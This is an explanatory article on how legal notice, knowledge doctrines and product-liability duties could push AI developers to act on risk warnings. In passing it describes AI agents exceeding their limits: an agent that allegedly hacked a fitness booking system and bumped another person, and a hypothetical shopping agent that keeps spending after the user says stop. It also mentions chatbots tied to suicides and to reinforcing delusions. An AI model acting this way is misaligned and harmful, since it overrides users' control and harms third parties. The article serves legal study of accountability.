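# Notice-triggered liability and whether it makes AI developers act on risk warnings

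## What notice-triggered liability is

Notice-triggered liability is any legal rule under which a company's duties or penalties grow once it has notice of a danger. Notice means a communication or event that alerts the company to a specific danger, such as an engineer's email about a weak part, a laboratory's report on a chemical or a letter from a regulator. These rules are spread across the law on defective products, the law on recalls and the rules for websites that host other people's material. Writers on AI risk are interested in them because AI developers receive many warnings, and it is unclear what makes a company act on one.

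AI developers are companies that train and release AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They learn about their models' dangers partly from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Many evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause serious harm if someone misuses the model or the model acts wrongly. One example is the ability to write a computer worm that spreads by itself. Developers also learn from incidents, in which a model has done harm or come close to it. In August 2026, the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* described a small incident in Australia. A man asked his AI agent, a model that can act on websites and accounts by itself, to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the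 class.

### Between negligence and strict liability

Most of the relevant rules belong to tort law. The New Jersey Courts' glossary defines a tort as an act or a failure to act that harms someone and gives that person grounds to sue for money, called damages. Compensatory damages, or compensation, make up for the victim's loss. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish conduct such as consciously disregarding a known danger. The person who sues, the plaintiff, normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, which Lawfare puts at more than 50 per cent.

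Under the tort of negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, which can mean more than customary care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a US court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost because the tug lacked one. Negligence disputes often depend on this comparison between the cost of a precaution and the loss it would have prevented. The company must also have been able to foresee the loss. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts typically refuse damages for unforeseeable injuries, but that foreseeability is a flexible idea, which judges sometimes interpret to reach the result they think fair.

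Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it took every proper care. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. They also apply it in parts of product liability, the law on harm from defective products. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) gives the usual US definition, under which a product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, its design, or inadequate instructions or warnings. A claim over inadequate warnings, known as failure to warn, is much closer to negligence than the word "strict" suggests, because it depends on whether the maker knew or should have known about the danger.

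Notice-triggered liability lies between negligence and strict liability. Before a warning arrives, a company can argue that nobody could have expected the harm. Afterwards that argument is much weaker, and some rules add a specific duty, such as telling users, taking material down or filing a report by a certain date. The company can still avoid liability by responding well, which it could not do under strict liability.

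How much a warning matters to an AI developer therefore depends on which standard courts apply to AI. Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. So plaintiffs will mostly have to prove carelessness, and an unanswered warning is good evidence of that.

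In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil (2024) lists the need to prove negligence as one of the main failings of current law, and proposes strict liability together with wider punitive damages. Under Weil's proposal, a warning would no longer decide whether a developer owes compensation, though it could still affect punitive damages.

### From a warning to a response

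In a hypothetical case, a developer sells an AI agent that shops online with the user's money. An outside tester runs the agent 200 times and tells it to stop partway through each run. It stops in 197 runs and keeps spending in the other 3. The tester emails the logs to the developer.

Three runs in 200 is 1.5 per cent, though the sample is small and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent. No customer has lost money yet. But if 10,000 users a month told the agent to stop, at a rate of 1.5 per cent it would keep spending the money of 150 of them.

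For the law to change what the developer does, five things have to happen:

1. A warning arrives. The tester's email identifies the product, the behaviour and how often it occurred.
2. The warning becomes knowledge. A court may have to decide whether the company knew of the fault if, say, only a junior contractor opened the email. Courts distinguish actual knowledge, which is what people in the company in fact knew, from constructive knowledge, which they attribute to a company because a reasonable company would have found the danger out.
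3. Knowledge brings a duty. Depending on the rule, the developer may have to warn users, repair the agent or tell a regulator.
4. Neglect of the duty brings a higher penalty. If the agent later empties a customer's account, the customer can point to the email and ask for punitive damages as well as compensation.
5. The company responds. Expecting that penalty, the developer retests the agent and fixes it before anyone loses money.

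Notice-triggered liability is meant to make developers act on warnings. For that to happen, someone at the developer has to believe that a court would find knowledge, a duty and a breach, and has to weigh that belief against the cost of delaying a product. The same belief could also lead a developer to stop inviting testers, because their warnings could give it that knowledge.

AI developers receive warnings from several sources. Staff notice problems while training and testing a model, outside testers send reports, users complain, and regulators write letters. The company's automated monitors also detect behaviour that nobody has complained about.

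### The 6D effect

The most direct statement of the idea in AI safety writing is *The 6D effect*, a short 2023 post by the researcher Stephen Casper. The name stands for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". Casper starts with discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, usually including emails. Plaintiffs struggle to hold a company liable for a risk unless they can prove that it knew, and an email that turns up in discovery supplies that proof. Companies therefore tend to avoid discussing risks in writing. Casper regrets this, but he argues that because a single email can do so much damage in court, sending one can make a company more careful, especially when the sender works there.

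The argument somewhat overstates what a plaintiff needs, because in negligence it is enough that the company should have known of the risk. But with an email showing that it knew, the plaintiff can avoid a long dispute about what a reasonable company would have discovered. Public officials also pay attention to documents. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its records of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

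Casper advises employees of companies that do risky work to insist on discussing dangers in writing and to speak up when they notice a problem. If the harm then happens, they should bring their warning to the court's attention during discovery. He suggests that those who suffer retaliation may have legal recourse, but notes that he is not giving legal advice. He also wants safety-focused companies, including AI developers, to adopt explicit policies of documenting all discussions of risk.

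He offers three legal disputes as evidence, but only the Ford Pinto case holds up well. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal recounted that the results of failed crash tests had reached the Ford officials who decided to go ahead with production.

The second is the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. Casper attributes the 2023 settlement in large part to fire-safety warnings that the building's managers had ignored and that came out in discovery. The Fire Protection Association's *Grenfell claimants settle civil case against 22 parties* reports that more than 900 claimants settled with 22 parties, including the managers, and the BBC's *Grenfell Tower fire* puts the sum at about £150 million. But the parties settled through alternative dispute resolution, so no court ruled on how much legal weight the warnings carried.

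Some of the warnings became public without a lawsuit. A resident had been raising fire-safety concerns on a blog since 2012, according to Inside Housing. The public inquiry uncovered more. Its final report found that a 2009 report to the management company's board had left out a consultant's finding of 19 breaches of fire-safety rules, according to Building's *KCTMO responsible for 'systemic failings' in fire safety management, Grenfell Inquiry finds*. Grenfell is strong evidence that an organisation can receive warnings for years and not act, but weak evidence that discoverable documents decide lawsuits.

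Casper's account of the third case, *Hardwick v. 3M*, appears to be wrong. He describes a class action over PFAS ("forever chemicals") that ended in 2022 with a ruling that the company had known of the risks since the 1970s and had been knowingly negligent. No such ruling exists in that case. Kevin Hardwick, a firefighter, sued ten companies in 2018. A district court certified a class in March 2022 (Ray, 2023, *Sixth Circuit Rejects Nationwide PFAS Class*), but this only allowed Hardwick to sue on behalf of a large group. The companies appealed, and in November 2023, after Casper's post, the Sixth Circuit vacated the class order and sent the case back for dismissal (*Kevin Hardwick v. 3M Co*, 2023). The parties had not yet begun discovery on the merits, and no judge or jury had decided what any company knew.

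Hardwick's case was dismissed because he could not say which companies had made the five PFAS compounds in his blood, so he could not trace his injury to any of them. Proof that a company knew of a danger does not show that it caused a particular injury. Victims of AI may often have the same problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example in which a criminal uses an AI system to help steal a woman's bank login, and she never learns that AI was involved.

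Ordinary product litigation supports Casper's general point, even if his examples don't. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of which hazards were known or knowable. It cites a ruling that admitted a manufacturer's own study of breast-implant risks to show notice.

One of the two main objections from readers of the post was that the effect produces too much caution, or caution in the wrong places. A reader who works on train systems said that drivers used to be able to sound their horns more softly than regulations require when passing through residential areas. Then someone pointed this out in an email, and new trains now have louder horns. By the reader's account, this has saved no lives and annoys everyone living near the tracks, but the company's lawyers no longer have to explain the email. This is one person's anecdote,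 but the mechanism is believable. A written warning makes a company attend to its legal exposure, which may have little to do with the size of the danger. Other readers added that even a mistaken email costs money to rebut in court, so lawyers have reason to discourage all speculation, including the useful kind.

The other objection was that an employee can testify about a warning that was never written down. If an engineer swears that she told the chief executive about a fault, the company can hardly reply that no record exists when its own policy was to avoid making records. It would more likely admit the conversation and say that other engineers disagreed. But some readers expected managers to say that they could not recall the conversation, which would leave one employee's word against that of several colleagues. *Grimshaw* partly supports both views, because it shows that testimony can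 prove what managers knew but that documents make the proof much harder to contest. The main proof of what Ford's management knew was the testimony of Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash tests. The California Court of Appeal also relied on two internal reports and on an admission by Copp's successor that supported his account.

Legal scholars disagree about how notice-triggered liability affects a developer's willingness to look for risks. Ramakrishnan expects the prospect of liability to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which he finds especially disturbing because society depends on those companies to discover them. Kierans and colleagues think that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure, and cite research in which judges, attorneys and insurers said the same about nuclear operators. The two claims are more compatible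 than they seem because they concern files with different contents. The tester's email about the spending agent helps show that the developer took care if the file also contains a dated retest, a fix and a notice to users, but without those records it is the plaintiff's best evidence.

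## How a warning becomes a company's knowledge

The rule under which a customer sues partly determines whether the tester's email about the spending agent gives the developer knowledge. US law recognises several states of mind short of certainty, and some rules require a more blameworthy one than others. The table lists these states of mind roughly from least to most blameworthy.

| State of mind | Meaning | How it might look at the agent's developer |
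|---|---|---|
| Constructive knowledge | Nobody knew of the danger, but a reasonable company would have found it out | Nobody tests whether the agent obeys an instruction to stop |
| Recklessness | Someone knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead | A manager hears that the instruction may fail and releases the agent anyway |
| Wilful blindness | Someone believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it | A manager who is almost sure that it fails cancels the test that would prove it |
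| Actual knowledge | Someone knows | An engineer reads the results of that test |

Constructive knowledge is enough for ordinary negligence, but higher levels of knowledge matter for punitive damages, statutes that punish "knowing" conduct, and safe harbours (legal protections that depend on meeting stated conditions). The distinction between recklessness and wilful blindness is especially important because courts often treat a wilfully blind company as if it had known.

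### Wilful blindness

The standard US test comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It chose a model made for a foreign market, which had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patent, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's, and he did not find SEB's patent. SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing Pentalpha's US customers to infringe, a claim that requires knowledge of the infringement.

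The U.S. Supreme Court held that wilful blindness could take the place of that knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both conditions. The justices could see no reason for not informing the lawyer except to let the company deny knowledge later.

The lower court had treated Pentalpha's deliberate disregard of a known risk as enough to show knowledge. The justices rejected this weaker test because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and because a company can be indifferent to a risk without trying to avoid learning the truth.

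So a developer that reads the tester's email and does nothing is probably not wilfully blind, though it may well be reckless. It would be wilfully blind if a manager already believed the tester and then cancelled a planned retest or told staff to keep the logs away from the engineers.

Whether the company counts as knowing a fact also depends heavily on how the plaintiff describes it. A manager who has read the email would think it unlikely that the agent will ignore any particular customer, since the failure rate was 1.5 per cent, but highly probable that it sometimes ignores customers. Plaintiffs will prefer the second description, which also seems fairer because the fault is in a product that every customer uses.

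Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, since a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude it is false. He would have let juries infer actual knowledge from a defendant's efforts to avoid evidence. In practice the difference may be small, because a cancelled test would help the plaintiff under either approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) pointed out that the ruling could extend to all federal criminal cases involving knowledge. The ruling does not bind state courts on state tort law, under which most claims against AI developers would arise.

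### Whose knowledge counts

A company learns things through people, so courts need a rule about whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under the basic rule, called imputation, a company is treated as knowing whatever its employees, senior or not, learn in the course of their jobs. A contractor's knowledge would normally count too if the company had given her the job of handling risk warnings. It is less clear whether the same applies to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but answer to an outside organisation.

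Attributing knowledge to a company is harder when no single employee knows enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had failed to file the reports that federal law requires for cash withdrawals over $10,000. The customer had used several cheques at a time, and the bank denied knowing that such withdrawals were reportable. The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew, so that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it.

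The appeals court approved this instruction, which lawyers call the collective knowledge doctrine. It reasoned that large companies divide information among departments, and that a company should not be able to plead innocence because nobody put it together. But the doctrine probably made little difference to the result. A former teller testified that the head teller knew the withdrawals had to be reported and once chose not to file because the customer was "a good customer". The jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, either through an employee or through flagrant indifference to its obligations.

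The D.C. Circuit (2010) refused to apply the doctrine under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false bills to the US government. The contractor SAIC had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials while working for companies with a stake in the matter, and a jury found that it had knowingly hidden these conflicts. The judges threw out the verdict on the False Claims Act counts because the jury instruction allowed liability even if no individual knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. They thought this would punish a failure of communication as if it were fraud.

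The False Claims Act treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. Plaintiffs may also be able to prove knowledge, then, by showing that a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its bills were false. Congress wrote this definition of knowledge to cover "ostrich-like" conduct by officers who insulate themselves from what their subordinates know.

Other areas of US law are also unsettled. In securities fraud cases, some federal appeals courts look for one employee with the guilty state of mind, some have been willing to combine employees' knowledge, and some also look at what senior managers knew.

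The disagreement could easily matter to an AI developer. Suppose the safety team knows the agent sometimes ignores an instruction to stop, and the product team knows next month's version will have access to customers' savings accounts. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company knows that it is about to connect an unreliable agent to customers' savings. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, a plaintiff would have to find one person who knew both facts, or show that the company kept the teams apart deliberately or recklessly. In an ordinary negligence suit, the plaintiff could avoid this dispute by arguing that a reasonable company would have made the two teams share what they knew.

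### General awareness and specific notice

AI developers know in general that their models misbehave, and most publish research about it. Copyright law has the most developed answer to whether such general awareness counts as the knowledge that triggers liability.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gives websites a safe harbour from liability for infringing material that users upload. A site can lose this protection if it does not quickly remove material that it knows is infringing. The same applies if it has "red flag" knowledge, meaning it knows of facts that make the infringement apparent. Viacom and other rights holders sued YouTube over about 79,000 clips. Their evidence included surveys in which YouTube employees estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of all streams contained copyrighted material.

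In *Viacom Int'l, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*, Judge José Cabranes (2012) held for a federal appeals court that such estimates were not enough by themselves, because a site must remove infringing material quickly and can do so only if it knows which items to remove. He held that actual knowledge and red flag knowledge both concern specific clips. The rights holders had argued that a red flag must require less detail, or Congress would have had no reason to mention both. Cabranes answered that the two differ in another way. A site has actual knowledge if it in fact believed that a clip was infringing, and red flag knowledge if it knew facts that would have made this obvious to a reasonable person.

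Later judges have interpreted "obvious" narrowly. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC*, an appeals court ruled that a site does not gain red flag knowledge merely because an employee watched some of a video that played nearly all of a recognisable song.

YouTube's internal emails were more damaging than its surveys. In 2005 one founder urged the others to be diligent about rejecting copyrighted material and mentioned a CNN clip of the space shuttle. Another wanted to keep the clip, reasoning that at worst CNN's lawyers would write in two weeks and YouTube would then take it down. Cabranes concluded that a jury could find from this evidence that YouTube knew about particular clips. He sent the case back partly so that the lower court could check whether the clips in the emails were among those in the lawsuit. He also held that a site can lose the DMCA's safe harbour through wilful blindness,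 even though the law does not make that protection depend on monitoring.

This reasoning applies only partly to AI. Developers usually fix a dangerous behaviour by changing the model or its safeguards rather than by deleting one output, so they need to know about a specific type of failure in a particular product. A paper reporting that AI agents sometimes disobey their users is closer to YouTube's surveys, and the tester's email is closer to the message about the shuttle clip.

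Tort law doesn't require a warning to take a particular form, but a good one leaves the company few excuses. It identifies the product and version, describes the behaviour, what triggers it and how often it occurred, and includes enough evidence for an engineer to reproduce the behaviour. It also goes to someone whose job is to act on such warnings.

### Letters from attorneys general

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, have sent AI companies warnings that seem meant partly as notice. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote about chatbots that held sexualised conversations with children. In December, 42 attorneys general of states and territories sent a broader letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Character Technologies, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

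The December letter listed cases of people harmed after using chatbots, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The signatories called for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers. They asked the companies to meet them and to commit to changes by 16 January 2026.

The letter was a request with no legal force, so a company broke no law by missing the deadline. It is useful as evidence because, after December 2025, none of the 13 companies could plausibly say that it had never heard of these harms. But a single letter to 13 companies is less specific than the tester's email. A company whose chatbot had no part in any of the listed deaths could argue that the letter made it only generally aware of a problem in the industry.

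The lawsuits that followed may test this. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Five of their states (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the December letter. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the core allegation is that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. The letter could help those five states show what OpenAI had heard about chatbot harms before it made any later safety claims, but not what it had heard before it made earlier ones.

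On the same day, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some chatbot features, but that a future buyer could lift the restrictions. The filing also gives any buyer notice of the states' concerns, so a buyer will find it hard to claim ignorance of them.

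### Flags that nobody has read

Letters and emails reach people, but a developer's automated monitors may flag far more conversations than its staff can read. Lawsuits over the death of Jonathan Gavalas and the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada have made these internal warnings a practical issue.

Imputation in its usual form does not reach an unread flag, because no employee knows anything that the law could attribute to the company. The most direct proposal for changing this comes from Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, who argues that a company's databases and AI systems are in effect part of its mind. What it knows should then depend on how quickly and reliably it can establish a fact. Perrier gives each available method of checking a fact a score between 0 and 1:

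score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + time taken ÷ reference time)

The error rate combines mistakes in finding documents, summarising them and verifying the answer. If each stage is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the combined error rate is about 14 per cent. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method. The company counts as knowing the fact if this score passes a threshold, which would vary with the stakes and the legal standard.

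Perrier then defines each step of the ladder in these terms. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a method that scores above the threshold, and constructive knowledge if it could have run one but did not. It is reckless if it relies on a system it knows is unreliable. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids an easy and accurate check, for example by filtering out alerts from a well-calibrated monitor. In one example, a medical device maker's monitor reports a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, twice the permitted 0.05 per cent. The example doesn't mention anyone reading the report, but Perrier concludes that the company now has actual knowledge of a potential defect and would be reckless to ignore it.

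The formula does badly when applied to actual numbers. Perrier ran a small simulation with 62 invented company documents and a threshold of 0.7. In one task, a keyword search found the right documents without error in 5.9 seconds but scored only 0.63, so under the formula the company did not know what its own search had found. An AI search took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. A court seems unlikely to decide what a company knew based on a difference of about four seconds. These scores imply a reference time of ten seconds. With a reference time of one minute, the keyword search would have scored 0.91 and passed.

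A more serious problem is that even an accurate monitor can be wrong in most of its flags when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a monitor is right 99 per cent of the time and checks a million shopping sessions. In 150 of them, the agent kept spending after the user told it to stop. The monitor would flag about 149 of those sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 68 would be correct. A person who read any single flag would therefore have good reason to doubt it.

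The account of wilful blindness also has a gap. The U.S. Supreme Court's test requires that someone believed the fact was highly probable, and the cost and accuracy of a check don't show what anyone believed. Failing to think of running a cheap check is evidence of carelessness, the lowest level of fault.

The proposal is most persuasive about constructive knowledge. As searching becomes easier, a company has a weaker excuse for not finding a problem, and one that built a monitor for a particular danger can hardly claim that it could not have been expected to check the results. Reading a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 flags would turn up about seven real failures, enough to show that the problem exists. A court could find constructive knowledge on this basis under ordinary negligence law, without deciding whether software can know anything. *Operational Agency* is similarly cautious.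 It uses an AI system's predictions as evidence of human choices without treating the system as a legal person.

### The tester's email again

The same warning about the spending agent can leave the developer on different rungs, depending on what happened after it arrived.

If nobody opened the email, the developer has no actual knowledge. But if it arrived at an address that the developer advertises for safety reports, a customer has a strong argument that the developer had constructive knowledge, since a reasonable company reads the reports it asks for. Wilful blindness would require more, such as a manager who suspected what the tester had found and set up a filter to divert her messages.

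If an engineer opened the email as part of his job, his knowledge counts as the developer's. But he knows only what the tester reported, and he might honestly suspect a mistake in her set-up. The developer can therefore still dispute that it knew of a fault, though not that it knew of a risk. If it keeps selling the agent without checking the report, a claim of recklessness becomes realistic.

Suppose the engineer then repeats the test 2,000 times and the agent keeps spending in 31 runs. The estimated failure rate is still about 1.5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval has narrowed to roughly 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. The developer now has actual knowledge of the fault and a good estimate of how many customers it will affect. If the agent had stopped every time, the test would have given the developer an honest reason to believe that the tester was wrong, and a dated record to show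 a court. Instead, the record shows that the developer knew of the fault by that date at the latest, and any delay in telling customers will count from then.

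## Duties to warn about and fix a product after a danger is reported

The developer now knows from its own tests that the shopping agent ignores about 1.5 per cent of instructions to stop. Product liability law largely determines whether the developer must tell customers, repair the agent or take it off the market. The starting point is the warning a product should carry when a customer first gets it.

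### What a customer has to prove

Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction on failure to warn, *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must show that the product carried a risk that the maker knew of at the time of sale, or could have known of from generally accepted scientific knowledge. California courts hold the maker to the knowledge of an expert in the field and presume that it keeps up with new discoveries, so an AI developer cannot defend itself by saying that it had not read published research on agents that disobey their users. The tester's unpublished result is not yet generally accepted knowledge, so the customer would need the email to prove that the developer actually knew of the risk.

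The risk must also pose a substantial danger in foreseeable use, and be one that ordinary consumers would not recognise. Most people who tell a shopping agent to stop would assume it has stopped.

Juries usually decide whether a warning was adequate. A statement in the terms of service that AI can make mistakes would be easy to challenge, because it does not tell customers that an instruction to stop may fail, or what to do if it does. A better notice would tell them to check their orders each time they tell the AI to stop, and to set a spending limit with their bank.

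Plaintiffs can also sue in negligence over a missing warning. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), they must prove that the company did not use reasonable care to warn of a danger it knew or reasonably should have known about. The company can defeat this claim if a prudent seller would also have stayed silent, but in California's version of strict liability, it does not matter whether its silence was reasonable.

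Under either theory, the customer has to prove that the lack of a warning contributed substantially to the harm. This is hard to show because it depends on what she would have done with a notice she never saw, and many people ignore notices. Some courts therefore presume that she would have heeded it. Jacobson (2022), in *Are My Warnings Enough?*, counted 16 states that expressly recognise this "heeding presumption". The others had rejected it or not settled the question.

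Ramakrishnan sees the presumption as part of courts' wider tendency to relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In one case, a ship's captain chose not to attempt a rescue of a crewman who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but the court still awarded full damages. An ignored warning can therefore serve both as proof of carelessness and as a reason for the court to be lenient about causation.

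The customer in the shopping example may have no failure-to-warn claim, however clear the tester's email was, because the only harm was that the agent overspent. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts often dismiss tort claims for purely financial loss and leave such disputes to contract law. A minority of courts allow recovery.

This problem does not arise with physical injury. Suppose a customer notices peanut biscuits in her grocery order and tells the agent to stop. The agent buys them anyway, and her allergic son eats one before she checks the delivery.

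### Warnings after the sale

Many dangers come to light only once a product is in use. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, addressed them in section 10 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A Restatement summarises US common law, and it binds nobody until a state's courts adopt it. Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm if it fails to give a post-sale warning that a reasonable seller would have given. A reasonable seller would warn if four conditions all hold:

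1. It knows, or ought to know, that the product could well injure people or damage property.
2. It can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. It can get a warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

Because the plaintiff has to establish every condition, a company can know of a danger for years without owing anyone a warning. Nutech, a Canadian company, built McMillan Electric's motors into home ventilators. Sometime after 2003, Nutech told McMillan about fires in the ventilators. Nutech recalled the ventilators in Canada in 2010 but not in the United States. In 2012, after about ten other fires, one caught fire in a house in Minnesota.

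Justice Chutich (2018), in *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.*, adopted section 10 for the Minnesota Supreme Court and held that McMillan had no duty to warn the homeowners. McMillan knew of a risk serious enough to justify a warning, but Nutech was its only customer, and McMillan had no records showing who owned the ventilators.

Chutich chose section 10 partly because of how it affects companies' incentive to warn. In an earlier Minnesota case about exploding truck wheel rims, the court had imposed a duty to warn partly because the maker had already voluntarily warned people. Chutich saw that this could lead a company to say nothing, hoping a court would then find no duty. Section 10 removes that incentive to stay silent, because a voluntary warning does not help create the duty.

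A single letter can supply much of the evidence. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, the plaintiffs relied partly on a letter that a lawyer sent in July 2003 to Textron, a golf car maker. The lawyer's clients had lost a family member who fell off the back of one of the cars, and they wanted Textron to put a warning there. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the information on within the company. Three years later, Roderick Jenks fell off the back of another Textron car and was seriously injured.

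Unlike McMillan, Textron could easily have found out whom to warn, because one of its dealers owned the car and used to ask Textron for replacement decals. The judge predicted that New Hampshire would follow section 10 and allowed the plaintiffs to present the claim at trial.

Most states impose some post-sale duty to warn, according to *Warning* (Lens, 2014). New Jersey's product liability statute includes one, as Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* describes. Courts applying the law of Illinois, Mississippi and Oklahoma have rejected such a duty, according to a survey by Bexis (2024), who writes for a blog that sides with product makers.

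Lens opposes a duty to warn based on what a reasonable maker would do, because a small maker can always warn its customers more cheaply than a large one can, so courts will tend to hold small makers liable and excuse large ones. The objection seems weaker for AI developers that have an account for every user, since they can message ten million people almost as easily as ten thousand, and a large developer's warning protects more people.

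### Recall and withdrawal

A warning alone does not remove a dangerous product from use. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it carelessly handles a recall that a regulator specifically ordered or that the seller started itself.

The drafters gave two main reasons, which Bexis quotes with approval. First, manufacturers constantly improve their products, and the cost would be incalculable if every safety improvement obliged them to recall older versions. Second, government agencies are better able than courts to gather the data needed to decide on a recall.

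Bexis lists rulings in which courts from dozens of states refused to create a wider duty, including one by New York's highest court about a lift truck. The list includes California, based on a 1993 case about an over-the-counter medicine, but California's jury instructions suggest otherwise. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025) lets a jury find a company negligent for not recalling or retrofitting a product if a reasonable company would have done so. It cites a 1972 case in which a manufacturer told the owners of its equipment about safety problems and offered to correct them for $500. The court thought a jury could still reasonably find the manufacturer negligent.

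This exception could matter a lot for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, and people are already suing AI developers there.

Pennsylvania took a different approach in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the estate of Catherine Lance sued the maker of Redux, a weight-loss drug she had taken. The estate argued that Wyeth was negligent to keep selling a drug it knew, or should have known, was too dangerous for anyone. It did not argue that Wyeth should have recalled tablets already sold. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court allowed the claim. According to Mondaq's *Lance v Wyeth a New Cause of Action in Pennsylvania*, the court viewed a maker's duty of care as a continuum that runs from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to stopping sales.

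The court had to assume that the estate's allegations were true, so it made no finding about what Wyeth had known. Under its reasoning, a company must withdraw a product only when nobody should be using it. The shopping agent obeys more than 98 per cent of instructions to stop, and many customers may find it useful despite the fault. A Pennsylvania court would therefore be more likely to blame the developer for a weak warning than for keeping the agent on sale.

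### Whether AI systems are products

These rules apply to AI developers only if AI systems count as products, which US law has not settled. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical one.

Some courts have since moved the other way. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) arose from the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a teenager in Florida who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app. The company argued that the app was a service. Judge Anne Conway held that it was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. One alleged defect was the app's failure to check users' ages. What a character said about suicide is closer to expression,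 but Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

Her distinction suits the shopping agent well. Its fault is that it keeps buying things, which has little to do with ideas or expression.

Conway made this ruling before trial, and it does not bind other courts. Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product, as Ramakrishnan notes. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California held that some design features of social media platforms could count as products, while a California state judge ruled that the platforms were not products. One reason to doubt that AI systems are products, according to Choi, is that teams of people continually manage and service them behind the scenes.

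Congress could settle the matter by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm they cause, including harm from inadequate warnings. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could bring claims. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee.

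Even a clear ruling that AI is a product would leave large gaps. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability covers only products a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially. It would not apply if thieves stole a model from the developer's servers, or if a criminal working for a trusted outside tester misused the copy the developer provided.

It also would not apply to a model that the developer uses only for its own purposes. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer uses an unreleased model to promote its other chatbots on message boards. The model confirms a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks him. The brother could sue for negligence but not for product liability.

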